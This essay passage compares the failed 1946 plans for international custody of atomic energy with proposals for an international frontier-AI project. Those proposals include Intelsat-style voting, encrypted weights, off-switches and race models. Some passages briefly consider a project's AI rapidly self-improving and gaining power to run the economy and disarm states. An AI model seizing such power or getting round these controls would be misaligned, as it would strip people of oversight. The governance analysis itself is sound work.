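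The plan also relied too much on the consultants' hope that the Authority could "denature" its fuel by adding another isotope of the same element, making the fuel useless for bombs but still good for power. They expected that a country that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. Critics attacked the idea almost immediately. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that the government published the plan on 28 March and that by 9 April Groves had convened Manhattan Project scientists to assess denaturing. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing turned out to be impossible. That is too sweeping for uranium, which cannot explode when diluted with enough uranium-238 until somebody enriches it again. But a bomb-maker can use plutonium of almost any isotopic mixture, and without safe plutonium the line between the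 Authority's work and everyone else's was much harder to draw.

### What Baruch changed and Gromyko proposed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan, and by the time he addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946 he had revised it to reflect his own views. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with a rival proposal five days later.

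| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns or leases the mines and runs all dangerous plants | The Authority manages dangerous plants but leaves more of the mining and refining to private firms | States keep them |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up at a late stage, with no date set | The United States gives them up once controls are working | All states destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
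| Violations | Other states take the warning and respond, alone or together | The UN punishes violators quickly, and no state has a veto | Each state punishes violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto remains |

The veto dominated the public argument. Baruch wanted to end it for punishing violations of the treaty. Otherwise, he said, a permanent member of the Security Council could break the treaty and then block its own punishment. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, thought the change did not matter. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they chose, including by going to war, without the Council's permission. If they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not help them. These critics were right. Baruch's demand gained him little and made agreement harder, because the Soviet Union was usually outvoted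 at the UN and saw the veto as protection. He also could no longer give up the demand in exchange for concessions, because he had so often told the American public it was essential.

The order of the stages mattered more. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium first, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what it wanted to know and then walked away. Baruch made this American advantage more obvious but did not create it, though he usually gets the blame. The consultants had also wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, and Acheson's committee had stressed that nothing in their plan obliged the United States to stop making bombs by any particular date.

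Gromyko reversed the American order of inspection before disarmament, proposing that the United States disarm before any inspections began. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, explains that Washington could not accept immediate disarmament without a way to check that the Soviet Union was not building bombs in secret. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Moscow never expected Washington to agree and made the offer largely for propaganda.

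At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because no control system could work without the Soviet Union. The Security Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, records that the commission admitted a stalemate in its third report, in May 1948. The General Assembly pressed the delegates to continue, and they kept talking until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

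### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied these years for lessons about governing AI, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning the plan faced so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have saved it.

Stalin's determination to have a bomb was probably enough by itself to prevent international custody. After Hiroshima he committed the Soviet Union to building one. He did not much fear an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A diplomat's memory after so long is weak evidence, but Stalin's spending supports it. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one, although the Soviet Union was much poorer and had just been through a ruinous war.

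American policy gave Stalin little reason to reconsider. Wallace objected that Baruch's order of stages would make the Soviet Union reveal its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, its only two bargaining cards, at the start. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. It is therefore impossible to know whether Stalin would have accepted a better offer, although nothing known about him suggests that he would have.

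Secrecy was harmful mostly in Washington. Groves used his control of information to win arguments about how long the American nuclear monopoly would last, and officials who believed it would last twenty years saw no urgent reason to give anything up. This helps explain American complacency, but it explains much less about Stalin's behavior, because his spies kept him informed.

Mistrust grew during the talks. The two governments quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and in February 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring turned many Americans against sharing anything. But mistrust is an incomplete explanation, because countries that trusted each other would hardly need a control system. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown their bombers where the Soviet plants were. This is the most persuasive of the explanations, since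 the problem would have defeated even sincere negotiators. The consultants had tried to avoid it by having the Authority own the plants instead of monitoring plants owned by others, but its geologists would still have had to travel all over the Soviet Union looking for uranium.

In 1948 Oppenheimer accepted that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the plan failed, but he also criticised the US government for relying on UN committees when it should have approached the Soviet leadership directly. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. They think the plan needed radically different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who worried far more about the distant future.

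They are fairly confident of that judgement but more careful about applying it elsewhere. They warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. That is slightly inconsistent with calling the outcome "overdetermined", unless the shock is something like Stalin's death. They would rather learn from how people made decisions than from the result, so their best-supported lesson is that a radical plan can become official policy when a new technology frightens people enough, as happened in 1946. They also have good evidence that such support disappears quickly. By 1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

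Some of their other lessons are much more tentative. They suggest that reformers should look for officials who are about to leave office, citing Stimson, who proposed cooperation with Moscow just before he retired, and Byrnes, who they say appointed Acheson's committee as one of his "final acts". But Byrnes remained secretary of state until January 1947, so only Stimson's example supports the suggestion.

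### Custody in part

Since 1946, governments have sometimes given nuclear material to an international body while keeping stocks of their own. They have also sometimes given up stocks that no international body took over.

The IAEA has powers of custody that it has hardly used. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much uranium that controlling every mine no longer looked possible. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over part of their fissile material to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. The agency's statute, in force since 1957, allows it to hold material that members contribute. The agency must guard this material against forcible seizure and avoid concentrating large amounts in one country or region, much as the consultants had wanted in 1946. Where the agency has safeguards rights over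 a project, it can require a country to deposit fissile material beyond the country's current needs, but must return it for peaceful use on request.

States could accept these powers because contributing material was voluntary. The main suppliers contributed little, preferring to sell reactors and fuel directly to friendly countries, which brought them business and influence. Between 1978 and 1982 a group of governments tried to design an international store for surplus plutonium, but they could not agree on the terms on which a country could take its plutonium back. The agency ended up mainly inspecting plants that states own, the arrangement the consultants had thought hopeless.

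The International Atomic Energy Agency owns one significant stock of nuclear fuel, about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which it has kept since 2019 at a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. That is enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy some at the market price if it has lost its normal supply for political reasons and its own nuclear material is under safeguards. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered 50 million dollars for this fuel bank, with money from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments gave another 100 million, which they did.

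The International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank was meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. Some developing countries suspected that it was a first step towards forbidding them to enrich uranium. The agency's board approved the bank in 2010 after making clear that countries would give up no rights by using it. That assurance made the bank acceptable, but a government determined to have its own enrichment plant can still build one. Kazakhstan, which had given up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s and mines more uranium than any other country, was glad to host the bank.

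The Multilateral Force would have gone much further by putting finished weapons under common ownership. In its best-known version, which the United States promoted from 1963, NATO members would have jointly owned 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles, with a multinational crew on each ship. Washington hoped this would give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own. The American navy tested a mixed crew on a destroyer. But the United States would have kept its own arsenal and a veto over firing the shared missiles.

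That veto made it hard to win support for the scheme. If Washington kept it, the allies would be paying for missiles they could not fire without American consent, and if Washington gave it up, other governments could start a nuclear war in its name. France refused to take part, Britain was unenthusiastic, and the Soviet Union objected strongly to bringing West Germans so close to nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964. His government later abandoned it, which helped clear the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and NATO instead set up a committee where its members could consult on nuclear matters. The consultants of 1946 had avoided a similar question by never saying whether the Authority would destroy the American bombs or keep them for the United Nations to use.

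States came closest to giving up separate possession with smallpox. In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories reported holding the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked them to destroy their samples or send them to a few secure centres, and by 1984 only two declared stocks remained, in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia later moved its stock to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia. The WHO regularly inspects both sites and its advisers review proposed research, but the United States and Russia still hold the virus themselves.

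Most laboratories had little reason to refuse. Vaccination had wiped out the disease by 1977, so few of them still needed the virus, and keeping it safely was expensive. In 1978 it escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, which made the danger hard to ignore. The two remaining holders have been much less willing to give up their stocks. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed destroying them, partly because scientists want them for testing drugs and vaccines, and partly because neither government can be sure that nobody else is hiding samples.

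They have grounds for that fear. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon by the tonne while it was one of the two authorised holders. In 2014 American government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and some still contained live virus. By 2017 Canadian researchers had built a related virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered by post, so a skilled laboratory might now be able to make smallpox without a sample from either holder.

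## International custody proposed for frontier AI

Training a frontier AI model requires thousands of advanced chips, so plans for international custody of AI start with control of chips, much as the 1946 plan for atomic energy started with control of uranium.

### What inspectors would have to judge

If governments agreed to cap training, each country could keep its data centres but not train systems beyond a set limit. Data centres training permitted and forbidden systems look much alike, so inspectors would have to find out what each one was computing, which its owner may have commercial or military reasons to hide. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that an international monopoly avoids this problem. If only one body may hold enough computing power for frontier training, any other cluster of that size breaks the rules, whatever its use. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants reasoned the same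 way about unauthorised mines.

A monopoly would have to track advanced chips, as a cap probably would, but it could leave much other work unrestricted, such as writing code and analysing data, provided states and firms could not create a transformative system without the monopoly's computers. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that nobody else would see any point in trying to catch up.

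International custody would reduce the inspection needed only if one body held almost all large-scale compute. The comparison with uranium is weak here, because the Atomic Development Authority would have had no civilian nuclear power industry to take over, whereas AI firms need large data centres to run models for their customers as well as to train new ones. If firms kept those data centres, inspectors would have to check that nobody was training models on them. If an international organisation took them over, much of the world's business would have to rent computing power from it.

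A monopoly on frontier AI also would not control smaller systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that if even modest AI could help a rogue group make a biological weapon, governments would need some form of worldwide verification anyway.

### Four designs

The design closest to the 1946 plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves. Narrow AI systems would remain legal. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to the moratorium.

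Other people want a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay roughly according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. "CERN for AI" often means a large public laboratory that would work alongside private firms, which would not be custody. CERN publishes its results, but if a laboratory published the weights of frontier models, anyone could become a holder. A CERN with custody of AI would therefore have to give up much of the openness that makes CERN attractive.

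Under Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, from 2025, one or more companies would develop AGI. Investors worldwide would buy shares in them, under stronger corporate governance rules and within a framework set by government. The model needs few new institutions, which is an advantage if AGI is close. But it spreads ownership much more widely than control, because foreign shareholders would have a claim on profits while a company's home government could still regulate the company or take it over. Bostrom includes measures to make such a seizure less likely.

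The most detailed design is the "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), modelled on the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and its allies would have a real say in a few major decisions. The philosopher William MacAskill reposted the note as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), where he says he has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead developers to make AI systems that behave as intended.

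| | MAGIC | CERN as a model | Open global investment | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States that sign | States | Investors from many countries | The United States and eight allies, with others free to join |
| Ownership | The consortium | A public laboratory | Shareholders | Members and other investors; contractors do the development |
| Votes | Members decide collectively | One per state | Shareholders, within government rules | In proportion to shares |
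| Security | Highly secure facilities | Open publication | Companies, within government rules | Encrypted weights in several parts, and off-switches |
| Outsiders | No share of the benefits | Published research | Can buy shares | Access and some equity, if they stop frontier training |

### How Intelsat divided control

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), President Kennedy's government wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries, and it wanted to forestall AT&T, the telephone company, whose planned system would have served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a worldwide system with foreign partners. Two years later the United States, several European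 countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the system.

The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The members expected the system to cost 200 million dollars. A member with a 2 per cent quota would pay 4 million, own 2 per cent of the satellites and have two votes out of a hundred.

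Quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts that share at 60.1 per cent. Later members could take up to 17 per cent in total, with existing members' quotas shrinking in proportion, and Forethought says this left the United States with at least 50.5 per cent. The two figures are slightly inconsistent, since 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9, and a floor of 50.5 would require a starting share of about 60.8.

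The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. But on fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, contracts and the type of satellite, the winning side needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, so even with all three on its side, the United States needed some European support. If the committee could not agree within sixty days on certain decisions about the first satellites, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes. The Europeans could then delay a decision but not block it if the other three sided with the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

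American control did not last. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. COMSAT also stopped managing the system, after a transition that ended in 1979. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. A U.S. Senate report argued that no company in a competitive market should enjoy the privileges of an intergovernmental body, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

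Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept for joint development of a strategically important technology. Its network reached every inhabited continent within five years. But the members' armed forces set up their own satellite systems, so no government gave up a military capability by joining. The United States could also have built the network without foreign technology, whereas for AI it depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories, which gives its partners more bargaining power.

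### What each member of an AI project would get

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are important to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would divide the project as follows.

| Owner | Share | What it would amount to |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | A majority on ordinary decisions |
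| Eight other founders | 15% | Just under 2% each, if they split it equally |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | About 0.9% for India and 0.03% for a country of five million people, if nearly every country qualified |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Votes for countries but not for companies |

New Zealand could therefore have about twice India's share, although India would get its share free and could buy more. MacAskill admits that this under-represents most of humanity, but defends it as perhaps the only arrangement the United States would accept.

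The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The second condition is essential, but the draft treaty in Forethought's note contains only the first. While the 23 per cent of shares on sale remains unsold, or if companies buy all of it, only 77 per cent of the shares carry votes. The United States, with 52 per cent of the shares, would then hold slightly more than two-thirds of the votes and could make major decisions alone, unless the treaty also counted the non-voting shares.

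A country outside the project would stay in good standing if it did not attack members and did not train models with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without permission. In return it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a small share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would be unable to trade in AI products. Under this scheme, outsiders could use the technology but would be unable to reproduce it.

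The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and first claim on scarce chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, or build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill concedes that governments are far from considering such threats today, but thinks this could change if they came to believe that superintelligence was close.

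### Keys, off-switches and interim charters

A government that hosts the project's computers could seize them, much as a country could have seized one of the Authority's plutonium plants under the 1946 plan. It would need to seize the weights only once, because it could then copy them.

One safeguard would make large training runs impossible without cryptographic keys from several states, much as launching a nuclear weapon often takes two people. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own. Each would want to study the mechanism closely before relying on it, but what it learns may also help it interfere with the mechanism. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that problem to further research.

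Control over training is not enough if one member can take the finished model. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and give each founding country part of the key, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. This protects stored weights better than weights in use, since a computer has to decrypt a model to run it. He would also place half the computing power outside the United States and let the leaders of every founding country switch off the data centres.

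He doubts that Washington would accept this, and suggests a milder version in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could disable that fraction. The stronger version also has a security problem, because if any founder can stop the whole project, a hostile state needs to hack or bribe only one of nine governments to stop it. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce that risk, but it would give a host that intends to seize the project more time to disconnect the switch.

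Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest a low-tech safeguard: building the data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. Taiwan's chip factories are already in roughly this position. The safeguard wouldn't require anyone to trust a rival's software, but it would work only if a government were willing to bomb an international organisation and did so before anyone had copied the weights elsewhere.

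Intelsat's founders set it up under an interim treaty, which required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and required the United States to call a conference within three months of receiving it. They hoped to have a new agreement in force by 1970, but it took until 1973. The interim treaty had no expiry date, so its terms applied until then. The delay suited the Americans, who had wanted to keep those terms for as long as possible.

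MacAskill would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1969 the American lead in satellites was expected to shrink, so the United States had reason to settle. An AI lead might grow, in which case the leading country would need the other members less each year. Those members would have a stronger negotiating position if the charter expired on a fixed date and they still controlled their off-switches.

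### A world government by default

*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) warns that an international AI project could become too powerful even if its safeguards work. The project's board would decide what the AI obeyed. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the board could control a system able to run most of the economy, build an army and disarm other states. The board would then govern the world in practice, even if nobody had intended it to.

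A single country's project could end up in the same position. A private company is less likely to, because its own government could take it over first. A multinational project might be the hardest for outsiders to restrain, since it could control the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer rivals. Forethought still prefers a multinational project, because its members could stop each other from turning it into a dictatorship.

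Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by every country. One argument is that moving from a single ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from several hundred million to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This reasoning makes the exclusion of most of humanity look minor, but the people excluded would have no vote, however many people inside the coalition had one.

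A better argument comes from a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. Only 31 per cent agreed in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought would also fix each country's voting power in advance, because a member might otherwise gain votes by creating digital citizens.

### China and the coalition

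China is the most important country outside this coalition. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would veto its inclusion, but he would invite it to join later. He also leaves out Taiwan, to make Chinese membership easier.

China would have to stop independent frontier training and accept an American majority, and its free share would be about the same as India's. This is a poor offer for the world's second AI power. If China refused, it might race harder, steal the weights or sabotage the project, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict it would sabotage an American one.

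The Intelsat precedent offers little reassurance. The Soviet Union had little need of an international system because most of its long-distance communication was domestic. It launched a rival network, Intersputnik, only in 1971, and the network remained small. China has a much stronger reason to compete in AI. The coalition's supporters can answer that a purely American project would frighten China at least as much and offer it less, which is probably true but does not make a partial monopoly safe.

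### What a single project would lose

Critics of a merger can point out that competing developers test different safety methods and expose each other's failures. If the only project chose a bad method, there might be no comparable system to reveal the mistake. Forethought adds that a large international bureaucracy could fall behind its rivals, or lose control of its AI through incompetence.

MacAskill would accept less competition in return for the ability to stop for even a few months during very rapid progress, which he thinks could be hugely valuable. The project could keep some competition by hiring two or more companies, as COMSAT did when it invited bids for its satellites, and having them test one another's models. But the contractors would still share one customer, and the project's board could overrule them if it was in a hurry.

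A ban on all frontier training outside the project would also stop companies from building useful systems. MacAskill's Forethought paper *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting only training runs that are both very large and aimed at dangerous abilities. These include designing pathogens and, most worrying in his view, automating AI research or chip design, which could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Companies could still develop AI to screen for cancer, and governments would pay for systems that help people make forecasts, analyse policy or negotiate agreements.

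He offers two ways to enforce this. Companies could ask permission for every large run, or they could train freely but face punishment if a model meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. The first option is more restrictive but less risky. Because so few companies can afford such runs, he thinks the project could audit models during training and place its own supervisors inside the companies. He compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work without listing every kind of fraud.

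The comparison makes the rule look better than it is. People who commit fraud usually know they are deceiving someone, but a developer may not know what a general model can do until it has finished training. Writing software is valuable to almost every business and is also much of what AI researchers do. MacAskill acknowledges that a user might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with some extra training. His narrower rule also removes much of the case for a monopoly, because supervisors would again have to judge what each large data centre was doing.

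### What governments have agreed

US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement also includes a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

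In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America and China had set up their AI dialogue to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the talks in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet there during a summit of Pacific economies on 18 and 19 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026).

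These aims are useful. A warning channel helps two holders avoid a crisis, and a joint project would need agreed tests for dangerous abilities. But under these aims, each country keeps its own chips and models, neither can veto the other's training runs, and both keep building.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a more demanding plan, in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI passed certain thresholds of ability, while governments drafted treaties. Forethought is unsure that anyone could enforce the treaties. A month is also very little time, since the talks on atomic energy that began in 1946 lasted more than three years.

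## Whether each further holder adds danger

The arguments for a small club and for international custody both depend on the premise that every further holder makes a catastrophe more likely. Waltz thought another nuclear state could make war less likely, because its enemies would become more careful. Both views can be right, since a new holder might have more accidents but face fewer deliberate attacks.

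### Accidents and quarrels

Suppose each holder has the same small chance, p, of causing a catastrophic accident in any year, and that one holder's accidents have nothing to do with another's. One holder gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p. All n holders get through T years safely with probability (1 − p)^(nT), so the chance of at least one accident is:

1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The table covers a period of 50 years and uses an invented value of one in a thousand for p. It also gives the number of pairs of holders that could fight each other, n(n − 1)/2.

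| Holders | Chance of at least one accident in 50 years | Pairs of holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 |
| 9 | 36% | 36 |
| 30 | 78% | 435 |

The number of pairs grows fastest because each newcomer forms a pair with every existing holder, so a tenth nuclear state would add nine pairs. But a pair is dangerous only if its members have something to fight about. Today's 36 pairs include Britain and France, and Israel and North Korea, which have little to fight about. However many holders there are, a newcomer with one bitter enemy among them adds one dangerous pair.

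The accident formula also treats all holders alike, although accidents involve particular warheads and crews, most of which are Russian or American. If risk were proportional to the number of warheads, a new state with 50 would increase it by less than half a per cent. To add as much risk as the average existing holder, that state would have to be about 27 times as accident-prone per warhead. Sagan gave reasons to expect inexperienced armed forces to be more accident-prone, but nobody has shown that the difference is that large.

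### The unilateralist's curse

A holder can also do harm through a deliberate decision that it believes is right. Suppose several firms could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, and all of them want what is best for the world. The weights become public as soon as one firm decides that the benefits outweigh the risks, even if every other firm disagrees.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, work out how often a group makes a mistake when any member can act alone. An action has a true value that nobody knows. Each agent estimates it with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action's harm equals one standard deviation of the error, a typical size for an error. One agent alone will wrongly act 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about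 50 per cent with four agents and 79 per cent with nine.

None of the agents has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. Their average estimate may be accurate, but the most optimistic agent makes the decision. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less.

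Bostrom and colleagues give an example from nuclear history. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the design, because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The governments that already knew the design had all chosen to keep it secret. (Bostrom and colleagues say there were thought to be four of these governments, but five had tested hydrogen bombs by then.)

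The curse is strongest when the value of an action is unclear. If the harm were three times the typical error in estimating it, the chance that at least one of 30 agents would act by mistake would be only 4 per cent. So the model gives little reason to fear that one of nine governments will start a nuclear war because it overestimates the benefits. It gives more reason to worry about open weights, since informed people disagree about whether publishing them does more good than harm.

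The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any member of a group can block something. MacAskill's plan for an international AI project would let each of nine founding countries switch off the data centres. If the benefit of continuing equalled one standard deviation of the error in each founder's estimate, and the founders judged independently, the chance that at least one would wrongly stop the project would be 79 per cent. A wrongful stop may be less serious than a wrongful release, because the founders can restart the computers.

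Holders could reduce the curse by requiring a larger apparent benefit before acting when there are more of them. In an example where the action's true value is also uncertain, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if the benefit looks larger than about half a standard deviation, and each of four only if it looks larger than a whole one. The group could also hold a majority vote, which does almost as well in the model as knowing the true value. But the firms able to publish a frontier model are the ones that thought building one was a good idea. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that a vote among only those able to act might be skewed for this reason, and consider including others who would be affected.

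One objection to the whole argument is that dissidents and inventors have often acted alone, against the views of most people around them, and turned out to be right. *The Progressive*'s staff would have claimed to belong to this tradition. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle might have done harm in the past, but suggest that people remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures. They add that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so heavily that the curse was a useful corrective. Both replies are plausible and hard to test. A better reason for caution with dangerous technology is that one mistake could do much more harm than most historical ones, and the harm could be impossible to undo.

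### Races between teams

Competition can make holders less careful even when all of them would prefer to be safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first advanced AI. Each team is assigned a random ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

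A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team can gain by changing only its own.

If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, a team with more rivals has less reason to be careful. Giving up a little safety improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added danger in its own AI only matters if it wins, which, with n teams, happens one time in n. Safety settles at µ/(en), or at 1 if µ/(en) is more than 1, so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when safety is 1.

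Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own ability | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
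| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

When µ is 1, dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in ability, and five teams are always more dangerous than two. When µ is 6, ability matters far more than dropping precautions. Five teams are safer than two in this case if each knows only its own ability, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

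The table also shows that teams take more risks when they know something about ability than when they know nothing, which counts against the view that openness makes a race safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race to AGI could be stabilising, because states that are unsure of each other's progress may miscalculate. Miles Brundage replies there that fierce competition is the problem, and says AI companies are already cutting corners on safety. The two arguments are compatible, since governments that can see each other's progress may be less likely to go to war by mistake but more inclined to skip a safety test when they see that a rival is close.

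Most of the danger in the model comes from the assumption that only being first matters. But AI companies compete repeatedly, releasing new systems every few months, and a company that comes second can still earn billions. If customers avoid unreliable systems, safety also slows a company less than it does in the model. On the other hand, the model includes only the winner's accidents, but a losing company can also release a dangerous system. A government could change the equilibrium without changing the number of teams by imposing a minimum level of safety.

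Armstrong and colleagues think merging teams would usually help, though a merger also concentrates power.

### When another holder could prevent a war

For deliberate war, as distinct from accidents and races, Intriligator and Brito argued in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981) that another nuclear state could reduce the chance of nuclear war. This might happen because a state that uses up its weapons against one enemy has fewer left to deter the others, so each additional rival gives it a reason to hold back.

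In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) assume that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may become nuclear, while a conflict between two nuclear states probably will not, because both fear retaliation. In their model, as more states acquire the weapons, the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

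If the danger depends on the number of pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons, and all such pairs matter equally, the next several dozen holders would make the world more dangerous. When n of the 193 UN member states have nuclear weapons, there are n(193 − n) such pairs. With today's nine holders, there are 1,656. The number would rise until about half of all states had nuclear weapons, when it would peak at 9,312, and it would not fall back to today's level until 184 states had them.

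The result looks much better for a region with two main enemies. Once India had the bomb, a Pakistani bomb removed South Asia's most dangerous pairing of a nuclear state with a non-nuclear rival. This helps explain why Bueno de Mesquita and Riker recommend selective proliferation, and Mearsheimer wanted something similar for Ukraine. But the argument assumes that two nuclear states will not fight a nuclear war, which is the main point in dispute.

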